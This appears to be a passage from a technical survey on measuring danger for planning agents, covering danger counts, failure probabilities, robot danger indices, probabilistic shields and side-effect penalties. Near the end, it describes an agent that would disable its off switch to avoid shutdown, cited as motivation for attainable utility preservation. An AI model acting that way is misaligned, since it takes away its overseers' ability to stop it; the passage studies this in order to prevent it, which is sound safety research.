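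Once dang is above the threshold again, the agent goes back to planning for its original goal.

Escaping reactively takes no planning, so the agent can do it immediately. But as the sword example shows, an agent that looks only one action ahead may keep its distance from the monster forever. Planning for a safe state works well in the platform game, where the solid platforms are safe and close together, but Chrpa notes that safe states are sparse in Dark Dungeon. Removing the source of danger is the only response that makes the rest of the journey safer, but it requires a suitable action. The hero can kill a monster, but the agent in the crossing can't stop a platform from shrinking.

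All three responses interrupt the original plan, and the agent may run into the same danger when it resumes. A planner that ignores events may well produce the same plan again. This does little harm on the platforms, because they will have changed by then. But a monster that stays in a corridor could keep the hero going back and forth until time runs out.

### Tests in Dark Dungeon

Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát tested these ideas by comparing agents that use the danger count with simpler ones. The reactive agent R1 follows fixed rules. N1 replans after every event and N2 replans only when its current action is inapplicable, as the agents in the platform tests did.

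The three danger-aware agents are called C1, C2 and C3, but these names do not always refer to the same agents. Chrpa's 2021 slides define them one way and his 2022 slides another:

| Agent | 2021 slides | 2022 slides |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If the current state has a count of 2 or less, plan to remove the source of danger | If dang is 2 or less, escape reactively to a state with a count of at least 3 |
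| C2 | If dang is 2 or less, plan to remove the source of danger | The same |
| C3 | If the current state has a count of 2 or less, move reactively to a state with a count of at least 3, then plan to remove the source of danger | If something disrupts the plan and dang is 2 or less at that point, plan to remove the source of danger |

An undated slide deck by Chrpa has the same definitions as the 2021 slides and cites only the 2017 conference paper for this work. So the earlier agents probably come from that paper, and the later ones from the journal article.

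The sword example shows the difference between checking the current state and checking dang. Suppose the hero's plan begins with a step to the right. C1 checks the current state, finds a count of 4, and takes the step. If the monster then approaches, the count is 2 and C1 makes a plan to deal with it. C2 finds before moving that the step has a dang of 2, so it starts planning against the monster one turn earlier. Its new plan may still begin with the same step, because the sword is on the right. The threshold therefore determines when the agent rethinks its plan, but does not forbid the dangerous action.

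Chrpa reports that, among the earlier agents, N1 and all three danger-aware agents reached their goal in at least 85 per cent of runs. R1 and N2 were quick when they won, but they won in fewer than 75 per cent of runs. C1 and C2 won in more than 90 per cent of runs and took a reasonable time to win, but C3 did not do both. C3 differs from C1 only in that it retreats before it plans, so the retreat does not seem to have helped.

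N1 does not account for danger, yet it did nearly as well as the danger-aware agents. However, it needed many calls to the planner and a long time per win. In these tests, counting the steps to a dead end saved a lot of planning and improved the success rate by a smaller amount. N1's result contrasts with the platform problems, where replanning after every event did worse than replanning only when necessary. This is probably because a monster some rooms away gives the hero time to act on a new plan, whereas on the platforms the new plan contains the same fatal step.

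The tests also varied the probability that the monsters move. More movement reduced N2's success rate considerably. The success rates of C1, C2 and C3 fell more slowly than those of N1 and N2, and C2 still won more than 80 per cent of runs in the more active dungeons. C2 differs from C1 only in looking at the next action as well as the current state, so this is some evidence for doing so.

The later experiments distinguished static, dynamic and "killer" monsters. They also included R2, a rule-following agent that can plan its path, and agent variants that penalise unsafe actions. The Chrpa, Pilát and Gemrot article covers both Dark Dungeon and the platform game. According to its abstract, agents that reason about danger reached their goals more often than naive planners or rule-based agents.

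The results are favourable, but the game suits the method because the hero can remove the main threat. The listed opponents are also fairly weak, since none of them accounts for outside events when planning. Chrpa argues that planners for Markov decision processes and nondeterministic problems usually don't scale well, and that Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates actions by simulating many continuations, may be less informative when few of the alternatives are viable. These are plausible reasons to expect the danger-aware agents to win, but a comparison in the same dungeons would have been better evidence.

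### Choosing a threshold

The Dark Dungeon agents react when the count is 2 or less. For the platform problems, Chrpa and colleagues used an agent that reacts when the next action has a dang below 2, and then plans a route to the closest safe state. This difference determines whether the agent can cross. Under the platform rule, it may step onto a large platform, which has a dang of exactly 2, but not onto a medium or small one. Under the dungeon rule, it would treat every platform as too dangerous and stay on the left bank.

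A lower threshold can be enough. In the crossing with two platforms, a bank is never more than one step away, so the agent would survive even if it rejected only actions with a dang of 0. It could then use medium platforms as well as large ones. If each platform has the same chance of changing every turn, whatever its condition, it is large a quarter of the time and medium a quarter of the time. The stricter rule therefore halves the time the agent can use each platform, without making this crossing any safer.

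The right threshold also depends on how fast the world changes. In the 2021 version of the platform game, Chrpa and colleagues gave the platforms between one and five sizes, so stepping onto a platform at its full size has a dang between 0 and 4. An agent that rejects anything below 2 can never use a platform with one or two sizes, even if a solid platform is right behind it. The count also ignores how likely each event is, so a platform that shrinks once a year gets the same number as one that shrinks every few seconds.

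### Why there is no guarantee

The danger count doesn't include how many turns the agent needs to escape. An agent on a small platform next to a bank has a count of 1 and can leave immediately, while an agent on a large platform with nothing around it has a count of 3 and may have no way out. No fixed threshold can separate these two cases correctly, because the agent with the higher count is in more danger.

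The agent's response can also fail. In the tests on the platform and ship problems, Chrpa and colleagues generated all plans with LAMA, a classical planner that does not account for events, so the planned route to safety may cross a platform that is about to vanish. They state that this method does not guarantee that the agent avoids dead ends, and the agent lost some runs in those tests.

An agent can obey the platform rule and still die, for example at a crossing with three platforms in a row. All three are large at the start, and the agent reacts if its next action has a dang below 2.

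| Turn | Agent's action | dang of the action | Platforms 1, 2 and 3 after the environment's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps onto platform 1 | 2 | medium, large, medium |
| 2 | Steps onto platform 2 | 2 | small, medium, small |
| 3 | Waits | 1 | gone, small, gone |
| 4 | Waits | 0 | all gone |

The first two steps meet the threshold. In the third turn the agent detects the danger, because moving to platform 3 has a dang of 0. So does going back to platform 1, which is also small and may vanish as the agent arrives. Waiting has the highest value, so the agent waits. Both neighbouring platforms then vanish, and in the fourth turn the agent has nowhere to go when platform 2 disappears.

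## Measuring danger by probability and severity

The danger count leaves out the chance of each event, so it cannot show how unlucky the agent was to die between two vanished platforms. A planner can account for chance by computing a *failure probability*, which is the chance that an agent acting in a given way reaches a failure state within a given number of turns, called the horizon. Unlike the count, this requires the modeller to supply a probability for every event.

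### The recursion

Let π be the agent's policy and h the number of turns left. The failure probability F(s, h) is 1 if s is a failure state. It is 0 if s is not a failure state and no turns are left. In every other case,

F(s, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · F(s′, h − 1)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and P(s′ | s, π(s)) is the probability of s′ when the agent follows its policy in s. The sum is the average failure probability of those states with one turn fewer to go, weighted by how likely each state is.

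To score a single action a, the planner uses a for the first turn and the policy for the rest:

F(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · F(s′, h − 1)

In the crossing with three platforms, the agent stood on the middle platform, which was medium-sized, with a small platform on either side. If each platform has a 30 per cent chance of changing in a turn, stepping onto a small platform has a failure probability of 0.30, since an agent that survives the step reaches a bank in the next turn. Waiting has a failure probability of about 0.21 if the agent then acts as safely as possible until it gets off. The agent therefore made the safer choice by waiting, although it died.

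*Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP* (Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues, 2019) uses a recursion of this kind for agents that learn from simulated experience. The result, called the threat of an action, is the chance of an accident in the current step, plus the chance of no accident in that step multiplied by the chance of one later.

The threat of an action is correct only if the agent follows the assumed policy afterwards. An agent could take a slightly risky action every turn, each time assuming it will be careful from then on, and never be careful. For this reason, Maeda and colleagues set the limit for a single action well below the limit for the whole mission.

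### Three ways of acting

The recursion gives a different number for each policy, and three policies are especially useful. Suppose the agent is on platform 1 in the two-platform crossing, with the left bank behind it. Both platforms are small, and the chance of change is again 30 per cent.

| What the agent does | Failure probability over three turns | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.66 | The threat from the surroundings |
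| Follows its plan, over platform 2 to the right bank | 0.30 | The threat to the current plan |
| Acts as safely as possible, by stepping back and staying there | 0 | The threat that no choice can remove |

The do-nothing version is useful if the agent might freeze or lose power. It is also the version most similar to the danger count. If dead ends count as failures and every applicable set of events has some chance of occurring, the danger count is the shortest horizon at which the do-nothing probability is above zero.

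The danger measure for the current plan helps the agent decide whether to continue with it. The measure can be too high, because an agent that replans may abandon the plan when conditions get worse.

For the safest version, the planner chooses the best action in every state instead of following a given policy:

F*(s, h) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · F*(s′, h − 1)

*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* uses the worst outcome instead of the average, so every state where the agent cannot rule out failure gets the same value. The probability of failure distinguishes between these states. An agent on a small middle platform with both neighbouring platforms gone has a failure probability of 0.46 even if it acts as safely as possible. If its chance of survival were one in a million, its failure probability would be 0.999999.

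A low F* does not make the plan safe. In the table, all of the 0.30 comes from the agent's choice to go forward. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) draw a related distinction between domain risk, where the same action can turn out well or badly, and policy risk, where a different action could have turned out better. They reviewed 72 papers on safe learning agents and found no general definition of risk.

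A program can estimate the first two versions by simulating many runs and counting the failures, but this works poorly for rare accidents. If the chance of failure is one in a million, a thousand runs will almost certainly show no failures.

### When count and probability disagree

The danger count and the failure probability can rank two states in opposite order. Compare a small platform that has a chance of 0.01 of vanishing each turn with a large platform that has a chance of 0.9 of shrinking by one size each turn. An agent on the small platform is in a 1-dangerous state, and an agent on the large one is in a 3-dangerous state. By the count, the small platform is the worse place to be. The chance that the agent dies while waiting is as follows:

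| Turns spent waiting | Small platform | Large platform |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

The values for three turns are 1 − 0.99³ and 0.9³. The large platform is better for one or two turns by both the count and the probability. From the third turn on, it is far worse. An agent should therefore choose the large platform if it needs two turns to prepare its next move, and the small one if it needs three.

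The failure probability of waiting on the small platform also depends on the horizon. After 69 turns, the agent is more likely than not to be dead. With no limit on the horizon, the failure probability is 1, as it is for any wait with a fixed chance of death per turn, so failure probability without a horizon is of little use for judging how dangerous a wait is.

The probability ranks these platforms better than the count does, but only if the 0.01 is right. If the modeller guessed 0.01 and the true value is 0.3, three turns on the small platform have a 0.66 chance of being fatal, while the count is still 1.

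### Many small risks

The two measures also differ in how they combine hazards. Suppose each of 100 ships has an independent 1 per cent chance of hitting an underwater vehicle during its mission. The chance that at least one hits it is 63 per cent. The danger count is the smallest of the counts for the separate ships, as long as no two ships have to act together to cause a dead end. If the nearest ship needs five turns to reach the vehicle, the count is 5 whether there is one ship or a hundred.

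To save computing time, Maeda and colleagues calculate the chance of a collision with each obstacle separately and add the results, instead of enumerating every joint arrangement of the obstacles. The sum is never lower than the true probability if the obstacles move independently given the agent's own state and the agent's choices depend only on that state. For five ships, each with a 1 per cent chance of collision, the sum is 5 per cent and the true probability is 4.9 per cent. For a hundred such ships, the sum is 100 per cent, which is too cautious to be useful.

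Philosophers disagree about which of these ways of combining risks fits the idea of safety. On one view, something is safe if the probability of harm is low. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, defends another view, on which something is safe if no close possibility involves harm. A close possibility, or close world, is a way things could easily have gone.

His subject is knowledge, where the harm is a false belief. Suppose a woman knows a thousand separate facts, and each of her beliefs has a small risk of being wrong. By careful deduction, she combines them into one long statement. If deduction extends knowledge, she now knows that statement, even though the risk that it contains an error is large. It seems that either she never knew the separate facts or she cannot extend her knowledge by deduction.

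Williamson rejects both options. If no close world contains an error about the first fact, and none contains an error about the second, then none contains an error about either. The same holds for a thousand facts, so the long statement is as safe as its parts. He requires safety to meet two conditions: closure, the property just described, and factiveness, which means that a harm one is safe from does not happen. Low probability meets neither, because small risks add up and a plan with a 1 per cent chance of failure can still fail.

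Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, object that an event with a high chance of happening must surely happen in some close world. For example, a washing machine with a high chance of breaking down could easily break down. Suppose a vast number of people each drop a marble, and each believes that their marble will land on the floor. On a natural reading of quantum mechanics, every marble has a minute chance of passing straight through the floor. With enough marbles, at least one will very likely do so, so this happens in some close world. The person who dropped that marble has a false belief in that world, so she doesn't know where the marble will land. Everyone else is in the same position, so it seems that nobody knows.

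The argument doesn't use deduction, so denying that deduction extends knowledge doesn't answer it. Limiting how much one person can know at a time doesn't help either, because each person has only one belief about one marble.

Williamson holds that, in extreme cases, people can know truths that are objectively improbable. To apply this to the marbles, one has to deny that every event with a high chance happens in a close world. This may be acceptable for knowledge about marbles, but it is much harder to accept for the vehicle among 100 ships, because one would have to say that a mission is safe when it ends in a collision 63 per cent of the time.

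Lotteries pose another problem for the modal conception. *Three conceptions of risk* points out that the probability of winning a fair lottery depends on the number of tickets, while every possible win is equally close to the actual world. Closeness therefore doesn't distinguish a lottery with ten tickets from one with ten million. The danger count also fails to reflect such differences in probability.

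The philosopher Duncan Pritchard defends the modal conception by comparing two bombs, each with a one in 14 million chance of exploding. One explodes if six particular numbers come up in a lottery. The other explodes if three bizarre things happen, including the Queen of England choosing to speak a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard considers the lottery bomb much riskier because little would have to change for it to go off.

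Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, presented the two cases to 105 people. Respondents tended to prefer the second bomb, but most judged the risk of an explosion to be equal. Ebert and colleagues also suspect that the stated odds for the second bomb are far too high to be credible. They estimate the real chance of the three events at about one in 125 billion, based on a bookmaker's quote for a similar football result. The preference is therefore weak evidence against the probability conception.

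Ebert and colleagues find an argument from everyday reasoning more persuasive. People often judge that they are unlikely to be late because a breakdown and a traffic jam are each unlikely. Ebert and colleagues call this checklist reasoning, and regulators do something similar when they disregard every risk below a fixed threshold. The reasoning is always valid if risk is defined by close worlds, as in the modal conception, but with probabilities it fails once the list is long enough. They still conclude that the modal conception is unsuited to the purposes a notion of risk has to serve. They favour using probability alongside a third conception, based on how abnormal an event would be.

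In planning, failure probability corresponds to the probability conception, while the safe label and the danger count correspond to the modal one. If the model is right, events alone never ruin an agent in a safe state, which is a form of factiveness. But the safe label is stricter than Williamson needs, because it covers every event in the model, however improbable. If the modeller included meteorite strikes, no state would be safe. Modellers leave such events out because they are improbable, so the modal measure also depends on a judgement about probability.

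### Severity

So far, every failure has counted the same. To distinguish a scraped hull from a lost vehicle, a planner can give each kind of harm a severity score and compute the *expected harm*, the sum of each harm's severity multiplied by its probability. The only change to the recursion is that it adds the harm done in the current turn to the average harm still to come. Maeda and colleagues define their general threat function this way, with an optional discount for later harm. Expected harm equals failure probability if the only harm is a failure with severity 1 that ends the mission and later harm is not discounted.

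According to Ebert and colleagues, professional risk managers usually define risk as expected harm, though this sounds odd in ordinary speech. A plane crash may have a higher expected harm than an irritating neighbour on the flight, but few people would say the risk of a crash is greater.

Two states can have the same expected harm and still call for different treatment. Suppose the underwater vehicle can take a rocky route, with a one in two chance of a scrape that costs €1,000 to repair. It can also cross a shipping lane, with a one in 1,000 chance of losing the vehicle, which is worth €500,000. The expected harm is €500 either way. But if the team has only one vehicle, losing it ends the project, whereas the team can repair a scrape and continue. When a single accident would be ruinous, Maeda and colleagues suggest limiting its probability directly.

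Errors in the estimates also matter more in the shipping lane. If the true chance of losing the vehicle there is one in 100, the expected harm is €5,000. On the rocks, the expected harm cannot exceed €1,000, even if a scrape is certain.

A defender of expected utility theory, which ranks options by the average value of their outcomes, can reply that €500,000 was the wrong figure. If the loss ends the project, its severity should include the project's value, and the two routes then no longer have equal expected harm. I think this reply works in principle. Broome (2013), in *A small chance of disaster*, accepts that a small chance of disaster may be the most important consideration in a decision. In his example of climate change, whether it is depends on a moral judgement about how bad the disaster would be.

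The modeller still has the difficult task of assigning numbers to outcomes as different as a repair bill and the end of a project.

People also depart from expected utility in the other direction, by ignoring very small risks. Martin Smith notes that this is common in daily decisions but that expected utility theory does not allow it. A planner that ignored every risk below one in 500 would cross the shipping lane on every mission.

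### A danger index for robots near people

A robot arm that works beside a person needs a measure of danger it can compute quickly, often without reliable probabilities for what the person will do. Engineers have built such measures from physical quantities. *Passivity-based control of robotic manipulators for safe cooperation with humans* traces them to injury scales from the car industry and credits Ikuta, Ishii and Nokata (2003) with the first systematic danger index for robots. Dana Kulić and Elizabeth Croft developed the idea further in 2005. In *Safe motion planning for human-robot interaction*, they describe their index and a later trial on people.

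The index has two factors. One is the arm's inertia about its base, which is larger when the arm is stretched out and makes a collision more forceful. The other is the distance between the robot's centre of mass and the person's. Kulić and Croft used this distance instead of the distance between the closest points so that the hand can reach the person while the bulk of the robot stays away. They left out stiffness because they consider it easier to reduce through mechanical design, and speed because this stage of planning determines only the path.

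In the version they usually prefer, the inertia factor is I / I_max, where I is the present inertia and I_max the largest safe value. The distance factor for a distance D is

f(D) = k · (1/D − 1/D_max)², with k = (D_min · D_max / (D_max − D_min))²

The factor is 0 beyond D_max, and the constant k makes it 1 at D_min, the smallest allowed distance. The danger index is the product of the two factors.

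For example, if D_min is 0.5 metres and D_max is 2 metres, k is 0.44. An arm with the largest safe inertia then has an index of 0.11 at 1 metre and an index of 1 at 0.5 metres. If the arm folds up until its inertia is 40 per cent of that maximum, these values fall to 0.04 and 0.4.

Kulić and Croft also tried a weighted sum of an inertia term and a distance term. Near the person, the distance term grows without limit and outweighs the inertia term, so the robot does little to reduce its inertia where a collision is most likely. With the product, both factors matter at close range, and neither matters when the person is far away. They recommend the sum only for large robots with few joints, because these robots cannot change their inertia much.

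The product resembles expected harm, since distance affects how likely a collision is and inertia affects how bad it would be. But an index of 0.4 is neither a 40 per cent probability nor an amount of injury. The index also includes no prediction of the person's movements, so someone standing still and someone walking towards the robot get the same value at the same distance.

The planner searches the arm's possible postures in two stages. It first prioritizes lowering the danger index, and once the index is below a threshold, it prioritizes reaching the goal. In a simulation with a PUMA 560 industrial arm, the resulting path gave the arm much lower inertia than a path planned without the index, and kept its centre of mass further from the person for most of the way.

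For the trial, 36 people sat facing a small laboratory robot arm while it made 12 movements in random order. The movements covered every combination of two tasks, three speeds and two planners, one with the danger index and one conventional. After each movement, the participants rated their anxiety, calm and surprise from 1 to 5. At medium and high speed, they reported less anxiety and surprise and more calm with the danger-index planner. At low speed, the choice of planner made no difference to their ratings.

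The choice of planner had a real but small effect, accounting for about 1 per cent of the variation in the anxiety ratings, compared with about 42 per cent for speed. The trial also measured how safe people felt, not how badly a collision would hurt them.

The next version of the index includes speed. Kulić's doctoral thesis, *Safety for human-robot interaction*, lists the relative velocity of the robot and the person among the factors that determine the force of a collision. In *Real-time safety for human-robot interaction* (2006), Kulić and Croft compute a danger index while the robot is moving. When the index exceeds a set threshold, the robot changes its trajectory to lower it, much as the agents in Dark Dungeon interrupt their plans when the danger count gets too low.

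## How an action raises or lowers danger

A danger measure gives each state a number. To find out whether an action makes things more dangerous, a planner has to compare the number after the action with a second number, the *baseline*. There are three obvious candidates:

- the danger before the action
- the danger after doing nothing for the same turn
- the danger after the safest available action

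Suppose the agent is on a medium platform, with solid ground behind it, a large platform on one side and a small one on the other. Its danger count is 2. The table shows each action's dang, which is the worst count the agent may face afterwards, and compares it with each baseline.

| Action | dang | Against the count before (2) | Against doing nothing (1) | Against the safest action (∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
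| Wait | 1 | worse | same | worse |
| Step back to solid ground | ∞ | better | better | same |
| Step to the large platform | 2 | same | better | worse |
| Step to the small platform | 0 | worse | worse | worse |

The step to the large platform leaves danger unchanged, lowers it or raises it, depending on the baseline. All three results are correct because each baseline measures something different. Comparison with the count before the action shows whether the agent's situation has deteriorated for any reason, including the shrinking of the platform. Comparison with doing nothing separates the agent's effect from the environment's. Comparison with the safest action shows how much safety the agent gives up.

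If the score is the danger after the action minus the baseline, the choice of baseline can't change which action scores best in a given state, because the planner subtracts the same number from every action's danger. The baseline matters when the planner limits the score, adds up scores over several turns or uses scores to determine whether the agent is to blame. For example, a rule against actions that are worse than waiting is useless on a small platform, because waiting there has a dang of 0 and even a step onto another small platform is no worse.

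### Adding up the changes

A planner might score a whole plan by adding up the changes in danger from one turn to the next. Let d₀ be the danger at the start and dᵢ the danger after the i-th action. The sum is

(d₁ − d₀) + (d₂ − d₁) + … + (dₙ − dₙ₋₁) = dₙ − d₀

Every value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The score depends only on where the plan starts and ends.

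Applying this to the crossing requires a measure that rises with danger and is never infinite. Converting a count of n to 1/(n + 1) works, since a dead end gets 1 and a safe state gets 0. When both platforms start large, dang is 2, 1 and ∞ after the three moves, so the danger goes from 0 to 1/3, then to 1/2, then back to 0. The changes add up to 0, the same score as staying on the left bank. An agent that ran across two small platforms and happened to survive would also get 0 if the planner scored it by the states it actually passed through.

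One remedy is to take the maximum danger along the way, which is 1/2 for the crossing. Another is to add up the danger levels instead of the changes, which gives a total exposure of 5/6. The two methods can rank plans differently. Suppose one route has two turns, each with a 10 per cent chance of death, and another has one turn with a 15 per cent chance. Ranked by maximum danger, the first route looks safer, although the agent dies on it 19 per cent of the time. The total ranks the routes correctly, at 20 against 15 per cent. As with the separate risks from several ships, the sum only slightly overstates the true probability when the chances are small.

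Adding up danger numbers that aren't probabilities doesn't approximate a probability. On the 1/(n + 1) scale, three turns with a danger of 1/3 add up to 1, the same as a single turn after which the agent may be dead. It therefore makes sense to add up probabilities, but to judge a plan by its worst count when danger is measured in counts.

### Why the safest action never improves matters

Let V(s) be the lowest failure probability the agent can achieve from state s, with no limit on the horizon. For every state that is not a failure state, the recursion for failure probabilities gives

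V(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

A minimum is never greater than any of the values it is taken from, so for every action a

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ≥ V(s)

The left side is the average danger after the action, and the right side is the danger before it. No action lowers the danger on average, and the safest action keeps it the same. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe action as one that leaves V unchanged. With this measure, the danger before the action and the danger after the safest action give the same baseline.

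The danger can still fall through luck. For the agent on a small middle platform with both neighbours gone, V is 0.457 if each platform has a 30 per cent chance of changing per turn. The agent can only wait, and one turn later there are three possibilities:

| What happened | Chance | V afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The platform vanished under the agent | 0.300 | 1 |
| The platform held and a neighbour reappeared | 0.357 | 0 |
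| The platform held and no neighbour reappeared | 0.343 | 0.457 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chances, is again 0.457.

Stepping back to the bank gets no credit under V because V is calculated as if the agent will take the best action, so it already included the step before the agent took it. Measures calculated as if the agent will stay passive do give credit. For example, the probability of failure if the agent does nothing falls to 0 when it steps back to the bank. A planner that should recognise protective actions therefore needs a measure that leaves out the agent's later choices, while V is better for detecting mistakes.

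If the agent always looks a fixed number of turns ahead, even the safest action can raise the danger, because after each turn the agent counts possible harm from one turn further into the future.

### Crossing danger and walking into a trap

In Chrpa's dungeon example, the hero's first step towards the sword raises danger relative to all three baselines, although it leads to safety. Changing the baseline therefore doesn't help, and the planner has to score the whole sequence of actions.

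The opposite error occurs when an action looks harmless but leads to danger later. Suppose an underwater vehicle enters a long channel with only one entrance while the nearest ship is far away. The first move has a high dang because the ship needs many turns to reach the vehicle. If the ship then enters the channel, the count falls each turn but may not reach the agent's threshold until the ship has blocked the way out.

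Scoring whole sequences of actions can expose both errors, but with four directions and a noop to choose from, there are 125 sequences of three actions and almost ten million of ten. Using V avoids this enumeration because V already accounts for everything that may happen later. Entering the channel raises V immediately if it creates a risk of being trapped, and fetching the sword leaves V unchanged if that is the hero's safest option.

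### Shields that allow some risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use the safest action as the baseline for a *shield*, a program that blocks an agent's more dangerous actions and lets it choose freely among the rest. For every action a, the shield looks up val(a), the lowest failure probability the agent can still achieve after taking a. The smallest of these values in the current state is optval. The shield allows the action if

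δ · val(a) ≤ optval

where δ is a number from 0 to 1. With δ = 1 the agent may only take the safest actions, with δ = 0.5 it may take up to twice the lowest risk, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. When the agent was stuck between two small platforms, waiting had a failure probability of 0.21 and stepping onto a neighbour had one of 0.30. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows both, and one with δ = 0.9 only allows waiting.

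The limit is relative because a fixed one could block every action in a state where all of them are risky. A relative limit always allows at least the safest action. If the agent stops making progress, the shield can temporarily lower δ.

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which a player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. They first observed the ghosts in small mazes to learn how they move, then computed the risk of each action over the next 10 steps. The results cover 300 games that the agent played while it was still learning.

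| Maze | Ghosts | Average score, without and with shield | Games won, without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360, 535 | 4%, 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196, 254 | 4%, 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221, −41 | 1%, 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129, 340 | 0%, 0% |

In a simulated warehouse, shielding a forklift at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16 to 71 per cent. These gains are large, but the baseline was weak, since the unshielded Pac-Man agent learned from three simple features, such as the distance to the nearest dot, and had no model of the ghosts. The larger mazes also show the effect of delayed danger. Jansen and colleagues explain that a shield with a 10-step horizon can't prevent three or four ghosts from encircling the player long enough for the player to finish the game.

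The formula has a flaw when a perfectly safe action exists. Optval is then 0, so for any δ above 0 the shield blocks every action with any risk, even one in a million. In the crossing example, an agent with a bank behind it could never step onto a small platform. This happened in all of Heck and colleagues' test problems, where the shield behaved exactly like one that permits only the safest actions. They therefore also tested a version that limits the difference between the risks instead of their ratio.

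Both versions judge each action separately, so small risks can add up. In an example by Heck and colleagues, the agent makes two choices, each between an option that adds no risk and one that adds a 10 per cent chance of failure, and then faces an unavoidable 10 per cent risk. Taking one risky option gives a failure probability of 19 per cent. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows the risky option at either choice, because 19 per cent is less than twice the unavoidable 10 per cent. But it also allows the agent to take both risky options, which raises the failure probability to 27.1 per cent. If the limit for the mission is 20 per cent, the agent exceeds it even though the shield allowed each action.

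To keep track of this, Heck and colleagues add up the excess of each action over the safest one. They call the sum the *incurred risk*:

incurred risk = Σ Pr(k) · ( Q(sₖ, aₖ) − V(sₖ) )

Here Q(sₖ, aₖ) is the average V after action aₖ in state sₖ, and Pr(k) is the chance of reaching that point along the agent's path. The budget is the mission's limit minus V at the start, which is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. The first risky option uses up 0.09. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and exceed the budget, so the shield blocks it. Unlike the sum of changes between observed states, this sum still counts danger that the agent has survived, because it includes each risk when the agent takes it, however the risk turns out.

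The budget still doesn't guarantee the limit, because a shield observes only the path the agent takes. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal door, and the limit is 0.5. An agent that would open the fatal door in only one room stays within the limit, while an agent that would open it in both is certain to die. When either agent reaches for a fatal door, the shield can't distinguish between them, and the incurred risk is exactly 0.5 in both cases. Heck and colleagues use such an example to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no shield can keep every agent within the limit without interfering with some agent that would have stayed within it anyway.

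They settle for shields that always keep to the limit but interfere more than necessary. Such a shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then adds choices from records of the agent's behaviour, as long as even the riskiest agent permitted by the enlarged list would stay within the limit. In a simulated drone delivery with a limit of 20 per cent, an agent that disregarded safety had a 24 per cent chance of failure. Limiting the difference in risk at each step allowed all the agent's choices and left its chance of failure unchanged. Allowing only the safest actions reduced failures to zero but permitted only 21 per cent of its choices. The best of the new shields permitted 66 per cent and reduced the chance of failure to 20 per cent.

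### Comparing with doing nothing

Researchers have studied the do-nothing baseline most closely in work on side effects, where the danger is to the agent's surroundings. Like Weld and Etzioni, they wanted an agent that doesn't break things nobody thought to mention. They subtract a penalty from the agent's reward instead of imposing a constraint, so a large enough benefit can outweigh a small disturbance.

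Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many possibilities an agent has closed off. Let R(s; x) express how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, lower if the way is long, and 0 if there is no way. With s as the current state and s′ as the baseline state, the penalty is the average over all states x of

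max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so it costs more than moving the vase aside.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with a set of auxiliary goals, each in the form of a reward function. Their method is called attainable utility preservation. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect under the i-th auxiliary goal after taking action a, and ∅ stands for doing nothing, the penalty is

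Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

The agent divides the change in its ability to achieve the auxiliary goals by a scaling factor, multiplies the result by a chosen weight, and subtracts this penalty from its reward. The auxiliary goals can be randomly generated, and five such goals were enough to discourage side effects in small grid worlds. The penalty also applies when the agent gains ability, because otherwise an agent facing shutdown could protect itself by disabling the off switch without being penalized.

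In both methods the designer has to decide what "doing nothing" means, and each option can lead to odd behaviour.

| Baseline state | Known fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The world at the start | The agent prevents changes that are none of its business | It takes a dish off a sushi conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work | It earns a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to break |
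| The world if the agent had skipped only its last action | Delayed effects go unpunished | It puts a vase on the belt, and the vase breaks some turns later |

With the last of these baselines, stepwise inaction, the vase is still intact when the agent receives its penalty. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline includes the breakage too. The solution is to simulate both branches further, with the agent doing nothing in each, and compare the results.

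Turner and colleagues give an example of how large the error can be. An agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two turns. Its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every turn it stays on, with later turns counting slightly less. At their default discount rate, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch next turn. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with being switched off would give 250. Their agent without a model of the world failed the test for this reason. A value that assumes the best later choices makes the present choice look less important, which is also why V gave no credit for stepping back to the bank.

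Krakovna and colleagues found that both kinds of penalty avoided the sushi and vase problems when they used stepwise inaction and simulated the branches further. They tested the penalties in tiny worlds and concede that computing reachability between all pairs of states isn't feasible in larger ones.

Krakovna and colleagues also describe a fault that further simulation doesn't remove. When a car is on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash at almost any moment, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, which is no loss compared with a crash. An agent on a small platform has the same problem, since almost any action compares well with waiting to die. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a sensible default, such as following the road, but this is hard to define without reference to the task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds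 on attainable utility preservation, still starts from a baseline action that somebody has to choose.

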